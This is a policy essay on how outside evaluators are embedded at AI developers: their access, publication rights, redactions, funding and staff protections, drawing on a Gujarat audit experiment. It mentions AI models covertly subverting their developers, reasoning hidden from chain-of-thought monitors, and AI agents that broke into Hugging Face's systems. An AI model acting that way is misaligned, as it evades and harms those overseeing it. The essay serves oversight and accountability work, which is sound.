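When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025 and its February risk report in spring 2026, Anthropic mainly supplied documents and answered questions. METR has also worked inside developers' systems. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, for example, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

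On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, but Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff office space and access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest.

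OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's agreement. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and a chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

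| Engagement | What the team examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the Evaluator Forum's letter | Priority risks, incidents and company practices | What senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction on listed grounds |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 and spring 2026 | The claims in a written report | Unredacted text, supporting documents, and answers to questions | Its review, after Anthropic had checked it; in 2026 Anthropic could also veto it |
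| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI alone received the 61-page report |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Levels of risk, incidents and practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
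| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Less than METR | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
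| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety case documents | Its report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | Model internals during training runs | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

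Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December 2026, and Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, so readers will not see how OpenAI applies these terms until 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### The claim and who may narrow it

The sponsor should write a claim that could turn out to be false, because a vague claim lets the developer answer a dissent by saying that it meant something else. Apollo's agreement does this well. Apollo will assess the claim that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers), that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

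These claims depend on one another. If a model could often subvert its developers without its reasoning giving it away, then finding no attempts in internal records is weak evidence that there were none. A team mandated to examine only those records could truthfully report that it found nothing and leave readers overconfident. Apollo's remit covers all four claims, so it can point this out. Apollo and OpenAI may still disagree about whether an evaluation was "strong" once they have seen its result.

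The mandate should also specify what kind of check the sponsor wants. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning, from robustness assessment, in which they use their own methods. It also describes outsiders who supply extra expertise or capacity, which is less about evaluating claims. A developer that commissions only confirmation can get a favourable report on well-run tests without anyone having tried different ones. The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. That is sensible when everyone agrees the model is far from the threshold, but an assessment team is often brought in because someone doubts this.

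OpenAI has previously scoped outside lab work as open-ended testing, in which teams use their own methods and arrive at a claim about some capability. This lets teams find problems nobody had listed, but their findings may not bear on the developer's public claims. A mandate can name a public claim to test and reserve part of the team's time for investigating anything that might bear on it.

The sponsor also has to fix which version of the developer's argument the team will review. Otherwise the developer can revise its report after seeing the criticism, and the published review will seem to have found little wrong. METR handled this well in the spring of 2026 by publishing two reviews, one of the report Anthropic had sent and one that allowed for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommends that readers use the review of the original. METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions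 of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that March, and promised a further review if later changes affected its opinion.

In the 2025 pilot, METR published one review, of the final text of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, and notes that an earlier draft of the review listed 6 and 17. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, which is a good result of the review. But readers need the higher numbers to judge how reliable a developer's first drafts are, and METR did well to disclose them.

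The parties then have to agree who may narrow the scope, and until when. At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected and the access the two agree on. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Readers can allow for a narrow scope if they know about it from the start. Narrowing by the developer after the team has found something is much worse, because it is likely to remove the part that mattered. Only the sponsor should be able to narrow the scope, with written reasons that the team can publish. If the developer is the sponsor, this power should go to its board.

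Teams also need a way to extend their work. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had refused the extra visits, the investigators would have had to report on incomplete records.

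### Models, data and staff

A developer that controls what the team sees can make a wrong claim look right without interfering with the team's judgement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. They also point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. If a sponsor writes the same word into a mandate, the developer is left to interpret it.

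The Forum's signatories ask for access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, but it withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

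A safety claim can depend on a model's architecture. In the 2025 review, METR wanted to use Claude's chain of thought as a guide to what the model was doing. That would have been unsafe if the model did a lot of unreadable computation between the words it produced. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm, in what it called an assurance checklist, that the model didn't do this and that other assumptions behind the review held. A checklist like this is a reasonable substitute when a developer won't give reviewers access to its records.

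However, a checklist's value depends on the accuracy of the answers. Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. The answers remain confidential, so outsiders know which questions METR asked but not what Anthropic told it.

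At OpenAI, Apollo can speak only to staff the company has selected and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in May. Apollo can check the monitoring records and publish if they show the gap. If the records are unclear, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

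Attestation is a reasonable way to avoid publishing a misunderstanding or rumour as fact. But a list of approved interviewees makes Apollo less likely to hear about the monitoring gap, and the duty to involve OpenAI may deter the engineer from coming forward. In the mandate, the sponsor should let the team speak privately to anyone, but can still require attestation before the team publishes what it hears.

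OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who will work in its offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These concerns are legitimate, but a developer could also use the screening to exclude sceptics. To prevent this, the mandate should limit objections to listed grounds, and the team should publish how many people the developer rejected.

#### The argument over "employee-like access"

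In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary agreements and thought the evaluators well chosen, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Korbak knows the earlier arrangement well, though OpenAI has since fired him. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment.

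The disagreement is partly about what the access is for. Transluce can probably judge many of OpenAI's alignment evaluations from the evaluations themselves, the transcripts and the models. A team that has to find out whether the company has overlooked something needs to see much more, because it can't request records it doesn't know exist. Access selected to fit the claims can therefore be enough to assess a narrow claim, but not a claim that the risk from a model is low overall.

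Developers have reason to worry about security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had had two notable security incidents that year, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that developers had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. During the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used company devices that never left the premises. Escorts and company laptops protect source code and have little effect on a team's conclusions, but an escort in an interview would probably make staff less candid.

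### Reporting and publication

A team that reports only to the people whose claim it is testing depends on them to pass on bad news. Under its terms, Transluce sends its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a sponsor shouldn't count it as an adversarial assessment.

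The public needs a separate route to the findings, and developers have been reluctant to give up control over it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (spring 2026) went through a publication review by Anthropic because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement. The main purpose was to remove sensitive information, and Anthropic removed nothing, but METR disclosed in an appendix that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR wrote that it aimed to limit such control to redactions in future. In 2025 it had relied on an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks but would not have approval over the conclusions.

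A veto makes silence hard to interpret, even if the developer never uses it. In the earlier example, team B dissents from 60 of 100 wrong claims and 45 of 900 right ones. If the developer blocks 80% of these dissents, whether or not they are correct, readers see dissents from 12 wrong claims and 9 right ones. Of the 979 claims without a published dissent, 88 are wrong, or about 9%. If the developer had blocked nothing, that figure would have been 4.5%. Readers already expected 10% of the claims to be wrong, so they learn almost nothing from the absence of a dissent.

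The team can recover much of this information by announcing the assessment when it starts. If readers know that a review is under way, and that the developer always lets favourable reviews through, they can infer that the 84 missing reviews were blocked. Of those, 48 (57%) concern wrong claims, the same share as for a published dissent from team B. In practice, reviews also run late or lapse for ordinary reasons, so a missing one is weaker evidence than this. Still, Anthropic's terms in the spring of 2026 were better than the veto alone suggests, because METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report.

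For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and controlled its text. This protects secrets without giving the developer a say in the conclusions, though a developer can still weaken a dissent by refusing to release the facts behind it.

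#### The October dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

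Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In June, though, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters had also seen a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

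Both companies want to protect trade secrets, as technology companies normally do. But someone judging a model's risk may need information that the developer considers valuable property, such as how it trained the model. Anthropic's argument for probation has some merit, since a new evaluator may misread what it sees. The argument would be stronger if the approval right covered only factual errors and ended after a fixed number of reports. SecureBio is currently in the lowest tier, where it needs approval to publish, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. That gives a new evaluator a reason not to offend the developer.

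Evaluators can soften their findings even where the developer has no veto. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their access "comes at a cost". A clause on editorial control doesn't remove this pressure. Sponsors could reduce it by agreeing on several assessments in advance, so that one unwelcome report doesn't endanger the next.

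OpenAI's agreement with Transluce contains a different restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It can report those results to the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them. The public will learn only about released models, although OpenAI has said these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. If the claim concerns internal use, the sponsor should reject such a restriction, or at least say at the start that the public report can't test the claim.

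### Redactions

The right to redact can become a veto if the grounds for it are broad enough. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded team sees. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has an additional protection, since OpenAI may not ask it to remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's redactions must fall within narrow categories fixed in advance. The Forum's signatories list intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety as legitimate grounds for redaction. They also want a time limit on the process. Without one, a developer could delay a report until it was no longer useful.

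METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report shows how an outsider can judge redactions. METR compared the complete and public versions and asked how large the redactions were, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements. Anthropic had marked each redaction in place, so readers knew that nothing had been removed elsewhere. METR found the redactions reasonable, and thought that disclosing the withheld details would have brought the public little benefit or done harm. It asked Anthropic to summarise the evidence on how far Anthropic's models differed in capability, since that evidence affected METR's assessment, and Anthropic added some information.

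Notice of a redaction alone therefore isn't a sign that the developer is hiding a danger. But readers need that notice, and need to know how the team's conclusion depends on the missing text. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected greater openness in future. Disclosure also has limits, as the heavy redactions in METR's October assessment at Anthropic showed. The mandate should protect the verdict, the team's confidence in it and its account of what the redactions removed. It should also require the developer to offer a summary in place of any redacted evidence that the verdict depends on.

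### Disputes and refusals

The mandate should name someone to settle disagreements between the team and the developer about access or redactions. Otherwise the developer usually wins, because it holds the records. Transluce takes a complaint first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can go directly to the committee if that isn't enough. METR can question Anthropic's redactions in public without revealing what they cover. This puts some pressure on Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell who is right. It would be better for both sides to choose an arbitrator before the work starts, someone whom the developer trusts with its secrets and who must rule within days.

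Finally, the mandate should settle whether the team can report a refusal as a finding. If it can't, a developer can refuse the request most likely to expose a problem and still receive a report that appears complete. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or protection of intellectual property, so it matters that Apollo's reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

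A developer's refusal to grant access usually gives the team better grounds to dispute the support for the developer's claim than to dispute the claim itself. A developer with trade secrets will refuse some requests whether its claim is right or wrong, so a refusal is weak evidence about the model. But if the developer's argument depends on records that the team couldn't examine, the team can properly say that the developer hasn't established the claim.

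### A model mandate

The developer, Harrow AI, and its model, H3, are invented. The sponsor is the risk committee of Harrow's board, which has appointed five people for ten weeks.

1. Claim. Harrow's risk report of 1 February states that there is less than a 1% chance that H3 will covertly damage Harrow's safety research during the next six months of internal use without Harrow noticing within 14 days. The team will say separately whether it accepts this claim and whether the report establishes it. It may publish its assessment of the 1 February text even if Harrow revises the report.
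2. Methods and scope. The team will check Harrow's tests and run its own. It may spend two of its ten weeks on anything that bears on the claim. Only the committee may narrow the scope, and the team will publish the date and the reason. If the team finds a gap in the records, it may extend its work by up to three weeks.
3. Access. The team will see what Harrow's own risk assessors see, including H3's checkpoints, training records, monitoring records and transcripts of internal use. Harrow may withhold customer data, legal advice and model architecture. A named executive will answer the team's written questions about anything Harrow withholds.
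4. Staff. The team may speak privately to any employee. It will publish what an employee says only if it has verified the statement or Harrow has confirmed it. If Harrow doesn't confirm a statement within five working days, the team may report that.
5. Members. Harrow may object to a member only on grounds of security or a financial conflict of interest. The committee will decide, and the team will publish the number of objections.
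6. Reporting. The team will deliver its full report to the committee and to Harrow on the same day, and may speak to the committee at any time without Harrow present.
7. Publication. The committee will announce the assessment before it begins. The team will publish its report 30 days after delivering it, and needs nobody's approval to do so.
8. Redaction. Within 15 days of receiving the report, Harrow may redact trade secrets, security details, and personal or customer data. It will mark each redaction, give the ground for it and supply a summary where the verdict depends on the missing text. It may not redact the verdict, the team's confidence in it, or the team's description of its limits.
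9. Disputes. Harrow and the team will choose an arbitrator before work begins. The arbitrator will rule on any dispute over access or redaction within five working days, and either side may publish its disagreement with the ruling, without revealing confidential details.
10. Refusals. The team will list every request that Harrow refused or delayed, the reason Harrow gave and the effect on the team's conclusions.

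## Paying and protecting the team

A team with a good mandate may still hold back criticism if the developer pays for the work and can choose someone else next time. In most markets for outside assessment, the company that an assessor assesses picks the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. An AI developer also controls access to the model, so it can end an evaluator's work even if it never paid the evaluator.

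This can change the findings even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose there are ten strict assessors and ten lenient ones, all honest, and, as before, one claim in ten is wrong. The strict assessors dissent from 60% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones, and the lenient ones from 20% and 1%. A strict assessor therefore dissents in 10.5% of assessments and a lenient one in 2.9%. If developers never rehire anyone who has dissented, about three strict assessors and seven lenient ones will still have work after ten rounds, even though no assessor has changed their standards.

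Payment may also affect individual judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

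### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo and her colleagues ran the most direct test of whether changing these arrangements makes auditors more truthful. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant hired and paid the auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

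These safeguards didn't work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

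- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

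The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants had suspended particles in their chimney gases at 75% to 100% of the legal limit, and that only 7% exceeded it. Back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

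The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

The study's averages allow a rough estimate of what a favourable audit was worth. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were really over the limit, and a reading that the auditor had passed still had a 34% chance of being a violation. Under the new system, nearly 40% of readings were over the limit, but an auditor's pass cut the chance of a violation to about 8%. (Both figures for passed readings would be higher if auditors had also wrongly failed some compliant ones.)

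About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the plants under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This suggests that accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

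The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and plants would still seek out lenient auditors if auditors weren't assigned. They also warn that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

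### What AI assessment could copy

Changing how AI evaluators are paid would probably improve their reports much less than it improved auditors' reports in Gujarat. Those auditors were selling invented readings for less than real ones would have cost, which AI evaluators are not doing. The experiment is still a good reason to separate evaluators' income from the developer's decisions.

The flat fee and the central fund are the easiest parts to copy, since they need only a body to collect and pay out the money. Random assignment is much harder. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, all trained to take the same measurements. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and evaluators specialise, so a sponsor might find only one or two teams able to judge a claim about biological weapons or hidden goals. An outside body can still choose the team, by lot when two or more qualified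 teams are available. The developer should be able to object to the choice on the grounds in the mandate, but not to dismiss the team.

Assignments should also last longer than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year where an auditor has to put a lot of work into learning how a client operates. An embedded team must learn a developer's code, staff and tools, and would waste much of that effort if it moved every few months.

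A sponsor could back-check some of an assessment team's findings by having a second team repeat a random fifth of its capability tests, or reread a random sample of the transcripts it classified, without announcing which ones. But nobody can measure whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low", so the sponsor can't check the overall verdict this way. For the same reason, paying the team for accuracy is a bad idea for now. Paying it for agreeing with a second team would reward both teams for guessing what the other will say, and paying it for each flaw it finds would encourage false alarms.

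Most AI assessments, which developers have accepted voluntarily, also lack a regulator with the power to punish. Better payment arrangements could make the findings more truthful without making anyone act on them.

### Who should pay

A sponsor can compare funding sources by asking who could withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Who could withdraw the money |
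|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Quick to arrange and can support a large team | The developer |
| Philanthropic donors | No money comes from the company under assessment | The donors, who may have strong views on AI risk |
| A voluntary industry fund | No developer pays its own assessor | Any large contributor, by leaving |
| A levy required by law | Developers can't leave, and income is predictable | The legislature |
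| Government, from general taxation | Independent of industry money altogether | Ministers, who may want the industry to grow |

Anthropic pays Accenture's Faculty directly. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and thinks funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture's wider business relationship with Anthropic is probably a larger conflict of interest than the fee. The two companies announced the partnership behind their joint business group in December 2025, and according to Tom's Guide each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture would still have that relationship to protect if an industry fund paid Faculty's fee, so a pooled fund needs a rule against other significant business with the developer, as the Evaluator Forum's signatories proposed.

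Anthropic seems to have a stricter standard for some evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding. Faculty can't meet the funding condition while it takes payment from Anthropic.

METR, which took no payment even for its Hugging Face investigation, relies mostly on philanthropy. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, against $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. METR lists foundations, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. It doesn't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but an earlier policy was looser. METR's founder,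 Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of its funding. She also said that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives, such as those created by free access to models.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money still has a lot to lose if it has built its research on the company's models and the company stops supplying them. A guarantee of continued access therefore matters as much to METR as a guaranteed fee does to Faculty. Donors can exert pressure too. Many fund work on catastrophic AI risk because they are worried about it, and a team that depended on them might find it easier to report danger than safety. Having many donors with different views reduces this problem.

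#### The case for paid assessors

Paid assessors may be able to do more. CNBC quoted Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school as saying the field of independent evaluators was "not robust enough right now". Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising partly limited its recruitment, especially given what AI companies pay. Commercial income can help evaluators grow quickly. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that tests models on industry tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

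A team's chance of dissenting from a wrong claim is its chance of finding the flaw multiplied by its chance of then reporting it. Suppose a large paid team finds the flaw in 60% of wrong claims and reports 80% of the flaws it finds, so it dissents from 48% of wrong claims. A small independent team that finds 30% of flaws and reports all of them dissents from only 30%. With these invented figures, the paid team is more useful as long as it reports more than half of the flaws it finds. A sponsor can judge the team's capacity from its staff, time and access, but can't easily tell how much it leaves out. The case for the paid team is therefore strongest for narrow technical tests that someone else can repeat, and weakest for the overall verdict.

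#### Pools, levies and licences

A voluntary pool is a reasonable next step because developers could set one up without a new law. But there are only a few frontier developers, so the pool could face a crisis if one left. Contributors should commit money for several years, and a separate board should allocate it. A levy would be better still, since a developer couldn't stop paying just because it objected to a report. Government money is also risky. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and evaluators funded by an administration with that view might not feel free to dissent.

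Many lawmakers are concentrating on licensing evaluators instead. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have governments license independent verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom and helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could become dependent on the large laboratories and "start rubber-stamping stuff". California has passed two laws on these organisations. But a licence is weak protection if the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors were licensed, could lose their licences for false reports and couldn't serve one plant indefinitely, but they still passed most of the violations.

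Disclosure costs much less than any of these reforms. The research group Epoch AI lists its paid engagements by client and year on its *Support us* page, including work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the list may leave out those under $30,000. Every assessor should publish such a list, with the amounts.

### Protecting the people involved

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI fired them a week later.

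Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said it did not explain what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

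OpenAI said an investigation into the three safety researchers it fired had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. In the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the firings were not about raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

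These accounts overlap, since OpenAI may have objected to how Korbak dealt with METR because it thought he had broken its rules. Outsiders can't tell whether he did, or whether the rules were the real reason. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, one from a team working on the control of very advanced AI, for allegedly leaking information. That case is no easier to judge, because Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

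The dismissals can damage later assessments even if OpenAI was right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will avoid them, and the team will hear less about problems.

The mandate should name the channels through which staff can talk to the team, and protect everything they say there. If an employee claims that a dismissal is retaliation, an arbitrator should see the developer's written reasons and evidence before the dismissal takes effect. The developer could still fire someone for passing secrets to outsiders outside those channels. Members of an internal team need more protection because their managers set their pay and promotion. A board committee should make those decisions instead, during the assessment and for at least a year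 afterwards.

#### Lawsuits and bans

In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish responsible testing. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported that outside testers feared companies would ban their accounts or take legal action. Embedded evaluators have permission to test but sign confidentiality agreements, so they are more likely to face a claim that their report revealed too much. The developer should promise not to sue over good-faith work within the mandate, and to cover the team's legal costs if someone else sues. A team that follows the redaction procedure should be safe from any later claim about the report's text.

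#### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. Someone who has just left a developer may be assessing decisions she helped make. Someone who hopes to join one has a reason to be agreeable, and AI companies pay enough to make this a serious concern. But long waiting periods would exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. A sensible compromise is to bar people from assessing a developer they worked for in the past two years, but let them assess others if they hold no shares in the industry. After the report, members should wait a year before working for the developer they assessed, and the sponsor should pay them for accepting this restriction.

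The same rule should apply to the evaluator's employer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. That refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a team whose owners might sell to the developer has a much stronger incentive to please it than a fee would create.

#### Funding after an unwelcome finding

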